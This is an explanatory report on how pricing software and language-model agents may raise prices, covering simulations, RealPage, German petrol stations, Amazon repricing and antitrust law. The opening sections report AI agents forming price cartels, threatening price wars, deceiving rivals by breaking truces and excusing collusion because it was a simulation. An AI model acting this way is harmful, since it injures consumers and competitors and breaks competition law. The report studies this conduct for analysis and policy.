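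Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors, but still did so. In one run, it considered whether other agents might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, agreed to a rival's plan and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. A little later, it wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that departed from the agreed price. It told one competitor that it and a partner had much larger reserves and that the competitor would run out of money first.

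Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many e-mails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its e-mails also concerned coordination.

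### Who said no

The vending machines provide the most evidence on refusal. In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had turned down collusion because it considered ethics more important than a short-term gain. When Opus 4.8 declined, it usually cited the risk of punishment.

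A model that objects to price-fixing may still consider or propose it. Fable 5 called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a similar change in Opus 5, which recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later proposed setting price floors and dividing up products. Fable 5 was firmer about insurance fraud, which it refused to commit even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so.

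Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often recognized that they were in a simulation, and sometimes used this to justify what they did. They might refuse more often if they believed that real customers would pay the higher prices. In every refusal, the model was either responding to a competitor or deciding on its own, so a model that rejects a rival's offer might still collude if its owner told it to.

A cartel can fail if just one seller refuses to join. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a seller that stays out can take most of the sales from those that agreed to charge more. GPT-5.5 won its Arena round simply by offering lower prices, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Fable 5, which had proposed every cartel in its five runs, finished last.

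### Is talk enough?

Like a public announcement, a private promise helps sellers choose a price but doesn't change what either of them earns by undercutting it.

In an Andon Labs experiment in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then immediately lowered its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the blogger Reece (2026).

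If the three had split the customers equally at $2.15, each would have earned about 22 cents per customer in the market. By charging a penny less, Sol could win nearly all the customers and earn 64 cents per customer in the market. Cheating almost triples its profit, while undercutting the monopoly price in the earlier example raises a kiosk's profit by 22 percent. Even if the others responded by selling at cost forever, keeping its promise would make sense for Sol only if it valued tomorrow's dollar at about 66 cents or more today.

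Models other than Sol also broke agreements. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. These counts would be easier to interpret with the number of truces each model made, because a model that makes more truces has more chances to break one.

A known end date weakens promises further. On the last day of a vending machine's year, or in the last of the 30 auction rounds, nobody can punish a seller for cheating. If sellers expect cheating on the last day, they lose nothing by cheating the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Real shops rarely know when competition will end, so their agreements might last longer than those in these experiments. But agents that follow this reasoning should never have formed a lasting cartel in the Arena, and Opus 4.8 seems to have formed one at least for a while.

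In Tran and Yu's asset-trading market, too, the agents that failed to punish forced deviations had mostly proposed acting together but never threatened a trader who might deviate. When instructed to retaliate, GPT-5.4-nano did so strongly enough to make the deviation lose money. A person who wants a cartel can therefore supply the missing threat by instructing the agents to retaliate.

Opus 4.8 wrote threats of its own in e-mails, but it may not carry them out. A forced-deviation test in the Arena would show whether it starts the price war it threatened.

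## One supplier for many sellers

The cartels in Andon Labs' simulations depended on e-mails, which leave a record. Sellers who get their prices from the same supplier never have to write to each other. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, calls pricing software an algorithmic cartel manager when it coordinates its clients' prices, and says that this form of algorithmic collusion has led to the most litigation.

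A supplier can raise its clients' prices by pooling their confidential data, by setting prices for their joint profit, by giving them all similar advice, or by retraining its software on the results of that advice. Of these, only pricing for joint profit normally requires the supplier to want its clients to compete less.

### Pooling confidential data

Suppose both kiosks send their sales to one pricing service throughout the day. When a coach party crowds around the first kiosk, the service raises that kiosk's price. If the service sets each kiosk's price using only that kiosk's sales, the second kiosk's price stays the same for a while, and some swimmers walk over and save money. If it pools the data, it can raise both prices at once, or cut both on a slow day.

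Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, find this pattern in a model where software adjusts prices to rapid changes in demand. If the software can use rivals' data, each seller's price responds more to both its own demand and its rivals', and prices move together more closely. The effect is stronger when one supplier designs the software for everyone. The supplier can cause these effects without wanting higher prices, just by using each client's data when pricing for the others, perhaps because that improves its forecasts.

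Pooled data also helps sellers who do collude, because it exposes secret discounts. A firm has less reason to cheat if its rival is sure to notice.

### Pricing for the group

A supplier can also calculate prices as if its clients were one firm. The table shows this for the four-seller version of the kiosk market, with a thousand people on the beach. The supplier maximizes its clients' combined profit, while every other kiosk maximizes its own.

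| Kiosks using the service | Clients' price | Other kiosks' price | Daily profit per client | Daily profit per other kiosk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $1.33 | – | $81 |
| 2 | $1.43 | $1.35 | $88 | $99 |
| 3 | $1.59 | $1.41 | $112 | $159 |
| 4 | $2.05 | – | $201 | – |

Most of the price rise comes when the last kiosk joins, because until then swimmers can still buy from an independent seller. The independent kiosks earn more than the clients because they can undercut the clients' high prices. Even so, every owner earns more by joining. The fourth earns $159 a day outside the service and $201 inside it, before any fee. She might subscribe just because she earns more with it, without knowing how it calculates prices or talking to the other owners.

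But once she has joined, she has a reason to ignore the service's advice. If the other three stay at $2.05, she can charge $1.50 and earn about $340 a day. A service that prices for the group therefore needs clients who follow its recommendations, either out of habit or because the software makes it awkward to do anything else.

Harrington, the economist whose strict definition of collusion appeared in the opening section, argues in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a supplier may want to help its subscribers agree on high prices, and may even want to recommend high prices without their knowledge.

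His earlier paper, *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), models a supplier that designs its software to maximize its profit from selling it. In this model, outsourcing makes prices follow demand more closely without weakening competition, which raises the industry's profit and leaves consumers worse off. The effect is larger when the products are closer substitutes.

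Competition probably survives partly because firms pay only for software that earns them more than they would make without it. If the service kept its other clients at $2.05 after one kiosk left, that kiosk's owner could earn $340 by undercutting them, so nobody would pay to stay. The table shows the case where the service instead lowers the remaining clients' prices to $1.59, which makes leaving unprofitable. A supplier's interest in high prices may therefore depend on how its software responds when a seller leaves.

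Harrington's *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion With a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm* considers a supplier that coordinates its clients' prices. The better its software is at adapting prices to demand, the larger the overcharge and the more the clients gain from colluding. Harrington concludes that authorities should examine even suppliers whose software is clearly useful.

A supplier could also end up pricing for the group by accident. If it tries new settings on all its clients in a town at once and keeps the settings that raise their average profit, it is choosing them for joint profit, even if its engineers only wanted a better product.

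### The same question to the same model

If every seller asks the same model for a price, the answers may match even if the sellers share no data. The earlier experiments with copies of one model raised this possibility, but it matters more when sellers rely on the model to judge things they can't observe, such as how much a customer will pay.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that predict each customer's willingness to pay and set prices accordingly. In its model, consumers are worse off when the firms' predictions are more correlated. The paper focuses on shared errors, because two accurate programs will often agree anyway.

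Suppose two online shops each mistake one bargain hunter in five for someone who will pay full price. If their mistakes are independent, a bargain hunter finds no low price at either shop only 4 percent of the time. If both shops use the same model, they make the same mistakes, and this happens 20 percent of the time, even if neither the shops nor the supplier planned it.

Sellers could also share a prompt. Bichler and colleagues cite Anthropic's published reference blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents with its Claude models. Merchants who start from the same template may have identical instructions. The wording could matter a great deal, since two GPT-4 agents with the cautious-sounding prompt P1 charged much more than two with P2. A published prompt resembling P1 might raise prices in many markets. Nobody seems to have tested this with a real template. An experiment could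 give the template to one, two, three or all four sellers in a market and compare the prices.

### Two sellers and one adviser

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a mathematical model that combines similar advice with retraining. In each round, two sellers ask the same pre-trained language model for a price. It recommends a high or a low price to each seller, and they follow its advice. Their profits depend on r, a number between 1 and 2 that measures how profitable high prices are. The table shows one seller's profit, with the value for r = 1.5.

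| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges the high price | 2r = 3 | r = 1.5 |
| Seller charges the low price | 2 + r = 3.5 | 2 |

These profits make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the low price as the tempting choice.

Two parameters describe the language model. The propensity, θ, is the probability that it favors high prices in a given round, and this preference is the same for both sellers. The output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that the advice a seller receives matches the preference. It ranges from 0.5, where the advice is random, to 1, where it always matches. Deviations from the preference are independent for the two sellers. The probability that both receive the high-price recommendation is

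θρ² + (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)²

and the probability that the first is told to charge the high price and the second the low one is ρ(1 − ρ).

After a number of rounds, the provider retrains the model. It compares the average profit of sellers told to charge the high price with that of sellers told to charge the low one, and shifts θ towards the advice that earned more.

When r = 1.5 and the model favors each price half the time, the effect of retraining depends on fidelity. With a fidelity of 0.85, sellers who receive high-price advice earn 2.62 on average and those who receive low-price advice earn 2.38, so retraining raises θ. With a fidelity of 0.7, the averages are 2.37 and 2.63, so retraining lowers θ. High-price advice leads to higher earnings only if the rival usually receives the same advice, which is more likely when fidelity is high.

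High prices can persist only if fidelity is above the threshold

ρ_c = ½ × [1 + √((2 − r)/r)]

The fidelity threshold is 0.789 when r = 1.5. It falls to 0.667 when high prices are more profitable (r = 1.8) and rises to 0.908 when they are less profitable (r = 1.2). Below the threshold, the model ends up favoring low prices whatever its initial propensity. Above it, the outcome depends on that initial propensity. With r = 1.5 and a fidelity of 0.85, a model that starts with a propensity above 0.154 moves to 0.846, and one that starts lower moves to zero. With perfect fidelity, the model comes to recommend high prices every time unless its initial propensity is zero.

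At a propensity of 0.846, both sellers charge the high price in 61 percent of rounds and earn 2.74 on average. That is about three quarters of the way from the competitive profit of 2 to the collusive profit of 3. Cao and Hu note that the occasional low prices would make this pattern harder for an investigator to detect.

Firms usually want consistent prices, so they tend to reduce a language model's randomness. Cao and Hu argue that this raises fidelity and can push a market over the threshold. Adding randomness would have the opposite effect, but it would not make every price competitive. At a fidelity of 0.7, a model that always favors low prices still recommends the high price 30 percent of the time.

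### How often the provider retrains

Retraining batch size also matters. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each of four batch sizes, with a fidelity of 0.85 and an initial propensity of 0.5.

| Rounds before each retraining | Runs that ended with high prices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 16 | 95% |
| 64 | 100% |

Averages from small batches are unreliable, so chance can push the propensity below 0.154, after which it tends to keep falling. Large batches prevent this. Providers typically release major updates every 6 to 12 months, so Cao and Hu expect large batches in practice. They also expect language models to start with a preference for high prices. They cite a 2025 study by Robinson and Burden, in which models cooperated 98 percent of the time when a game was presented as a real business situation and 37 percent when it was set in an imaginary world.

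This result is theoretical and involved no experiments with language models. In the theory, sellers also don't punish a rival for undercutting the high price. At the propensity of 0.846, a seller who ignored the advice and always charged the low price would earn 3.11 instead of 2.74. The model doesn't learn this from retraining, because retraining only compares rounds with different advice, and in most rounds where a seller was told to charge the high price, its rival was too. Cao and Hu assume that sellers follow the advice because overriding it takes time and people tend to trust algorithms. Sellers who sometimes override it lower the effective fidelity.

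The shared preference is also a strong assumption. Random variation in two separate calls to a language model is normally independent, so something in both prompts, such as the same weather or news, would have to tip the answers the same way in a given round. The modeled sellers also don't give the language model a record of past prices, although almost every experiment described so far included one.

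Finally, retraining requires the provider to learn from its customers' pricing. Cao and Hu give three examples of data sharing, but two concern settings for consumer accounts, and in the third, developers choose to share data with xAI in return for credits. Even a provider that collected pricing conversations might not train its model to maximize its customers' profits. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' queries out of the training data, so retraining cannot explain the high prices in their experiments.

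In June 2026, Cao and Hu revised the paper and renamed it *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*. The new title better suits a model without punishment. The revised summary adds that using different AI providers would push the market towards competition. Lee's experiments with mixed markets did not consistently support this.

### RealPage and the landlords

The best-documented shared supplier is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords and property managers. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) traced the spread of such software from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used it. After RealPage bought its main competitor, LRO, in December 2017, more than 95 percent of users of such software were RealPage customers.

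RealPage says its software first uses a building's own rents and vacancies to decide whether a rent should go up, down or stay the same. It then uses aggregated, anonymized rents from many sources to estimate how sensitive renters are to price, which determines how large the change should be. So even by the company's own account, data from other buildings influenced the rents it recommended.

Renters began to sue in October 2022, and by April 2023 the courts had combined 20 cases. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, claiming that it had reduced competition among landlords and monopolized the market for this kind of software. In January 2025 the department added six large landlords as defendants. According to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026), the government alleges that RealPage ran landlords' nonpublic information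 through its software to align their prices.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Under the terms, its software may not use competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive data when it calculates a rent, and RealPage may not train its models on data from active leases. This seems to leave room for training on leases that have ended. According to the Justice Department, RealPage must also:

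- avoid models that estimate the effect of location for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing users;
- stop surveying the market for sensitive information;
- keep nonpublic data and pricing strategies out of its meetings about the software;
- accept a monitor appointed by the court and cooperate in the case against the landlords.

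These terms deal mainly with pooled data and with features that could make clients follow high recommendations. They do not stop competing landlords from using the same software, so those landlords could still get similar advice based on public data.

Press reports leave the settlement's status slightly unclear. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), published on 18 May, calls the approval final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. Another Justice Department judgment describes the RealPage judgment as entered, which fits the headline. *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026) reported that a judge gave final approval in March 2026 to the settlement with Greystar, one of the landlords. Mealey's reported a final judgment for a second landlord, LivCor, on 1 July.

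RealPage maintains that its data pushed rents down, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025).

### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim found some support for RealPage's claim. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used pricing software charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies than similar buildings that didn't. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, buildings that used the software charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Software that simply adapts to the market faster would produce this pattern.

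To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighborhoods where different shares of buildings used the same software. If the software only helped buildings adapt faster, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. Instead, buildings using the software charged higher rents and filled fewer apartments where more of their neighbors used the same program. The share of neighbors using the other company's program made no significant difference. However, costs might also have been rising in neighborhoods with more users, which would also raise rents and lower occupancy.

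They therefore estimated what renters in ten cities would pay for different apartments, and compared two assumptions about how landlords set rents. Assuming that users of the same software maximized their joint profit explained the rents better than assuming that each maximized its own. This was true of RealPage's users and of LRO's users before the merger, but there was no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. There was none for the merged company either, perhaps because RealPage had not yet combined the two systems.

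These tests are about prices, and Calder-Wang and Kim say they did not detect an act of coordination. They had no access to the software. Errors in modeling renters' behavior or landlords' costs could lead to the wrong explanation, although comparing two models reduces that danger.

The estimated overcharge varies a good deal.

| Estimate | Overcharge per apartment per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
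| Calder-Wang and Kim, paper of 18 February 2026 | $25 | about $1.5 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, slides of 24 February 2026 | $53 | not given |
| White House economists, December 2024 | $70 | more than $3.8 billion (2023) |

The February paper multiplies its estimate of $25 a month by about 4.2 million apartments, which comes to $1.26 billion a year, not $1.5 billion. Six days later, in slides for a conference at the Federal Trade Commission, Calder-Wang and Kim gave an average of $53 without explaining the change. The average rent in their ten cities was $1,431, so the two figures are about 2 and 4 percent of rent. They think $53 is probably too low, because landlords who don't use the software can also charge more when its users do.

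The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to separate the effect of coordination from the software's other effects. The totals in the table come from the NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs of Pricing*, a summary by a housing advocacy group.

Even a true cartel of landlords might not be able to raise rents much. According to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a nearly full building can't take in many renters who leave a more expensive one. Its owner therefore gains little when a neighbor raises the rent, so landlords have little to gain by coordinating. Occupancy averaged 94.8 percent in the ten cities Calder-Wang and Kim studied.

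Pooled data alone could also have raised rents. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that sharing information can change prices even when no landlord colludes, and propose a way to separate this effect from that of collusion. The distinction matters for the remedy because a ban on sharing data may also remove the fast price cuts that helped renters in the recession.

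### A good tool attracts rivals

Landlords who all buy the same software may have made no agreement, since each has reason to buy a program that fills apartments in a recession. In the kiosk example, each owner gained by subscribing even though the service raised everyone's prices. Widespread adoption alone is therefore weak evidence of an agreement.

Harrington proposes a statistical test for such a plan in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (2024). The average price charged by firms that use the software should rise with the number of users if the firms agreed to adopt it, but should not depend on that number if they adopted it independently. Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of neighborhoods fits the pattern expected from an agreement, though costs may also have affected prices.

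The kiosk table shows a problem with using that pattern in court. The clients' price rises from $1.43 to $2.05 as more kiosks subscribe, although the owners never agreed on anything. The price rises because the supplier chose on its own to price for the group, which Harrington says suppliers may have reason to do. A positive test could therefore reflect the supplier's conduct rather than an agreement among its clients.

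Competition between suppliers might limit the damage. ThinkSet, a magazine from the consultancy BRG, argues that a developer that recommended excessive prices would lose out to rivals whose clients could undercut its own. It adds that clients can set the same program to different goals, such as gaining market share or clearing stock. Ezrachi and Stucke doubt that competition between suppliers is enough, arguing that several pricing hubs can tacitly align their prices, even in markets with many sellers. In the rental market, the lack of significant coordination between RealPage's users and LRO's is some evidence against their view.

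People may also learn to use these tools more competitively. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants played a series of repeated pricing games. In the first game, prices were higher among players who could hand their decisions to an algorithm than among players who couldn't. By the fifth game, prices were lower among players with access to the algorithm, partly because those without it had learned to charge more.

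### In court and in state law

US courts have reached different results on shared pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of Las Vegas hotels sued over a program that recommended room rates. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case. It held that the hotels had not restrained competition when each bought a license from the same supplier, because they remained free to set their own rates. The guests had by then dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, so the court did not have to decide whether there was a hub-and-spoke agreement. The guests also did not claim that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

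Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, thinks the Ninth Circuit was wrong and prefers the Justice Department's approach. He notes that hotels could switch on an "autopilot" feature that put the recommended rates straight into their systems, and that hotels followed the recommendations most of the time. The kiosk market partly supports his point. A recommendation that nobody has to accept can still raise prices if enough sellers accept it, though each could then profit by refusing.

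Renters have had more success at the early stages. A federal judge in Tennessee allowed most of the combined renters' case against RealPage to go ahead in December 2023, and a judge in Seattle did the same in December 2024 in *Duffy v. Yardi*, a case about a competing program. The Tennessee judge wanted to weigh the software's effects on competition, while the Seattle judge held that the alleged agreement would be illegal whatever its effects. Both judges decided only that the renters had alleged enough for their cases to continue.

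Some states have written rules for shared pricing software. California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to forbid anyone from distributing a common pricing algorithm while coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. Hovenkamp thinks the amendment would have changed the result in *Gibson*. That is doubtful if the claim depended on coercion, since he says the hotels didn't have to accept the recommendations. New York passed a law in October 2025 that applies only to housing. It bars landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyzes rental data from several owners, even if no one coerced them.

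McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law does not adequately address RealPage's methods, and that new laws should single out the harmful features and leave the rest of the software alone. For RealPage, the obvious candidate is pooled confidential data. But a law aimed at that feature would not cover a supplier that gives similar advice without collecting rivals' data.

These cases all concern programs built for pricing, not language models. The suppliers advertised the programs to competing firms, and RealPage also collected those firms' data. A company that sells a general language model may not know which of its customers use it to set prices. Cao and Hu cite OpenAI's statement that 92 percent of Fortune 500 companies use its products, but those companies presumably subscribed for many reasons, and a court would have trouble inferring an agreement about prices from their subscriptions.

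Alibaba's Xianyu marketplace is closer to a true hub, because it offers many competing sellers real-time price recommendations from one system built on a language model. The platform can see all their listings and could compare the prices of sellers who follow the advice with those of similar sellers who don't.

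## What real markets show so far

The evidence on language models described so far comes almost entirely from simulations. The rental studies examined real rents, but older software. In January 2026, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* noted that firms had begun pricing with language models too recently to generate large-scale public data. In August 2026, Fish and colleagues cited two field studies of earlier pricing algorithms, one on German petrol stations and one on Amazon sellers. Apparently nobody has yet published a study of what happened to prices in a real market after competing sellers adopted language models.

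### Where generative AI already sets prices

A few companies have said that they use generative AI for pricing, but they differ in how much control they give it.

| Deployment | Does the AI set the price? | Do rivals use similar tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Vend, a small real shop | Yes, Claude had authority over prices | None known |
| Delta | It determines a portion of domestic fares | Several airlines have adopted such tools |
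| Virgin Atlantic | Unclear | Several airlines have adopted such tools |
| Alibaba's marketplace Xianyu | No, it recommends prices to sellers | Yes, competing sellers get advice from the same system |

Claude had the most freedom in Project Vend, but a single shop can't show whether competing agents coordinate. Delta's announcement suggests that its software does more than advise, although an analyst may still approve the fares. "Generative AI" is a broader term than "language model", so the airlines' tools may work differently from the agents in the experiments.

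### Counting job advertisements

Most firms don't announce how they set prices, so *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) estimates adoption from job advertisements. It covers nearly all US online job postings from 2010 to early 2024 and counts those that required AI skills and contained the word "pricing". These rose from 0.12 percent of all pricing jobs in 2010 to 1.34 percent in early 2024. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) puts the share at about 3 percent in 2025.

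Part of this growth reflects a decline in other pricing jobs. Pricing jobs of all kinds fell from 0.93 to 0.59 percent of postings between 2010 and early 2024. Over that period, AI pricing jobs grew elevenfold as a share of pricing jobs but about sevenfold as a share of all postings.

Job advertisements are a rough measure of adoption. According to the Kansas City Fed (2026), Deloitte posted the most AI pricing jobs, and it may have wanted many of these hires to advise its clients. The count also misses firms that buy pricing software from a supplier, as many small sellers do. Because it includes machine learning of every kind, it doesn't show how many firms use language models.

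Adams and colleagues find that firms that increased their share of AI pricing jobs also increased their markups faster, measured as sales divided by the cost of the goods sold. Between 2010 and 2023, each extra percentage point in that share was associated with an additional 0.26 percent growth in the markup. For a bottle of water that costs $1 and sells for $1.47, this is less than half a cent over thirteen years. The link is statistically significant only when the researchers control for firms' initial characteristics. When they divide firms into three groups by size, the link appears only in the middle group.

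This correlation between AI pricing and markups is not evidence of collusion. Firms with higher markups in 2010 were somewhat more likely to adopt AI pricing later. Adams and colleagues explain the link with a model of a firm that has no competitors and uses AI to learn what its customers will pay. The firm's markup rises because its prices fit demand better.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must disclose their prices, which creates a detailed record that both researchers and pricing software can use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this record in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study AI pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same main title.

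Nobody published a list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from four aspects of each station's behavior:

- how many times a day it changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes;
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how strongly it responded to local weather.

For each of these, they found the week in which the station's behavior changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which is consistent with when the software was released.

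Stations that adopted the software might have raised their margins anyway. For example, a station that expected a nearby rival to close might have bought new software and raised its prices, without the software causing the increase. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidize new technology, and it is unlikely to base that decision on competition around one station.

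With this method, they estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. They were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none did. If the kiosks began at the competitive price of $1.47, a 40 percent higher margin would bring them to $1.66, a price index of about 0.4. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues put the average increase at 9 percent, and the increase in two-station markets where both adopted at 28 percent.

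The best evidence that the software weakened competition is that its effect was much stronger at stations with competitors than at local monopolies. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without nearby rivals should have gained from it too.

Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment or price matching. Ordinary competitors follow price cuts too, as Tran and Yu's baseline showed, so a faster response doesn't prove punishment. Brown and MacKay's theory offers another explanation, in which software that reacts quickly makes discounts less attractive without any intent to punish. But in the theory's simplest version, prices rise as soon as one seller has faster software, whereas German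 margins rose only when every station had adopted the software.

The study also can't show whether neighboring stations used the same supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If competing stations shared this supplier, pooled data or similar advice could have raised their margins even if no program had learned to collude. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

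### Price cuts and resets on Amazon

Several sellers on Amazon may offer the same product, and most purchases go to the offer that Amazon features on the product page. Staying featured depends heavily on price. If a rival cuts its price by 1 percent, a seller can lose more than half its demand.

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Musolff studied these sellers with data from a repricing software company. The data showed when sellers switched the software on, so Musolff didn't have to infer adoption from prices. The main comparison follows 27,314 offers before and after adoption.

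At first, the software made products cheaper. Sellers that adopted it lowered their prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by about 10 percent. Adopters cut their prices by about 7 percent on the first day. The lowest price in the market hardly moved that day but fell by about 9 percent over the next two months. Prices had been stable in the two weeks before adoption, so the fall probably did not continue an earlier trend.

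Repricing companies later developed "resetting" strategies to avoid endless undercutting. A seller using one undercuts its rival until the price reaches a set minimum, then jumps back to a high price and waits for the rival to follow. The rival's software usually follows because it is programmed to stay just below the competition.

Suppose a product costs nothing to supply and 20 − p customers buy it at a price of p dollars. A monopolist would charge $10 and earn $100. Now suppose there are two sellers, one that always undercuts slightly and one that undercuts until the price reaches $8 and then resets to $12. The price repeatedly falls from $12 to $8, averaging $10. The sellers' combined profit is $96 at the top and bottom of the cycle and higher in between.

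Musolff shows why the average price can equal the monopoly price. A seller that sets the best range for its resets will choose a top and a bottom price that earn the same profit. If profit falls equally fast on both sides of the monopoly price, the monopoly price is halfway between the two. Customers then pay the monopoly price on average, even though the sellers spend nearly all their time undercutting each other.

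In this model, high prices need two different strategies. Two sellers that only undercut each other drive the price down to cost, and so do two sellers that both reset. If sellers meet in random pairs and a share s of them only undercut, the average price is

average price = cost + 2s(1 − s) × (monopoly price − cost)

Since 2s(1 − s) is never more than one half, the average price across all pairs is at most halfway between cost and the monopoly price. Resetting is harder with more sellers, because if two of them always undercut, they keep following each other's low prices and ignore the seller that resets.

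The data partly support the model. When a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. In a market that had first seen the 10 percent fall, this rise would return prices to roughly where they started. But price cycles were relatively rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. Musolff's method for finding cycles may miss some, since it counts only runs of at least four cycles, each with at least seven price steps under the initial criteria.

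*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that the link between pricing algorithms and higher prices on Amazon is weaker, or even reversed, where customers find it harder to search for products. Sellers also bid for advertisements, so algorithms that bid less aggressively could lower sellers' costs and leave room for lower prices.

### The same price from different causes

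Suppose a researcher sees both kiosks charging $1.80 for water. If a bottle costs them $1, that is well above the competitive price of $1.47. But if the cost has risen to $1.38, the demand formula gives a competitive price of $1.80. The kiosks would sell the same number of bottles in both cases, so even with complete records of prices and sales, the researcher would need cost data to tell the two cases apart.

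A change in customers' preferences could also explain the price. If the cost is still $1 but customers care twice as much about the differences between the kiosks (μ = 0.5 instead of 0.25), the competitive price is again about $1.80. Sales would be about 8 percent lower than in the other two cases, but to notice this, the researcher would need to know what demand was like before.

Petrol is relatively easy to study because stations sell much the same fuel and its wholesale price is known. Costs are harder to observe on Amazon. Musolff had sales and reported costs for only 4,035 offers, whose sellers were probably more sophisticated than most. Prices for these offers fell slightly after sellers adopted automated pricing, but the fall was not statistically significant, and sales and profits declined. Musolff cautions that these offers don't represent the whole sample.

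Even with good cost data, a higher margin after adoption does not prove collusion. Clark and Ershov point out that the software may just be better at charging more to customers who are willing to pay more. For example, a station might raise its price at the hours when drivers are in a hurry. Comparing monopolies with competitive markets, as the German study did, helps to distinguish such pricing from weaker competition, but many industries have few local monopolies to compare.

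Language models will be even harder to detect from outside. The German method relies on sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusts its prices. A firm that replaces older software with a language model may already adjust its prices many times a day, so the switch might not cause such a change.

A model's retirement could provide clearer evidence. When a provider withdraws an old model on an announced date, every firm still using it has to switch at about the same time. The switch could change their prices, since different models charged very different prices in the same market in Lee's simulations. If several competing sellers' prices shifted within days of a retirement while their costs stayed the same, researchers would have evidence that the sellers used the model and that it had affected their prices.

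## Which routes competition law reaches and which remedies have been tested

Competition law mostly punishes firms for how they came to charge a high price, and a high price that they reach without contacting each other is usually legal. Showing that a language model raised prices would therefore not prove that anyone broke the law.

### Agreements and concerted practices

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts now ask whether competitors agreed to limit competition, which the Supreme Court has described as a "meeting of minds". Harrington explains in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019) that a shared understanding is not enough, because courts almost always want evidence that the firms communicated. Two sellers that reward and punish each other without communicating are colluding by Harrington's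 economic definition, but they commit no offense because Section 1, in Judge Richard Posner's words, "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete".

Claimants rarely have a record of the agreement. They can instead show that prices moved in parallel and add "plus factors", which are further evidence that makes a conspiracy more plausible. Ezrachi and Stucke give as examples exchanges of confidential information and conduct that would have hurt a firm if it had acted alone.

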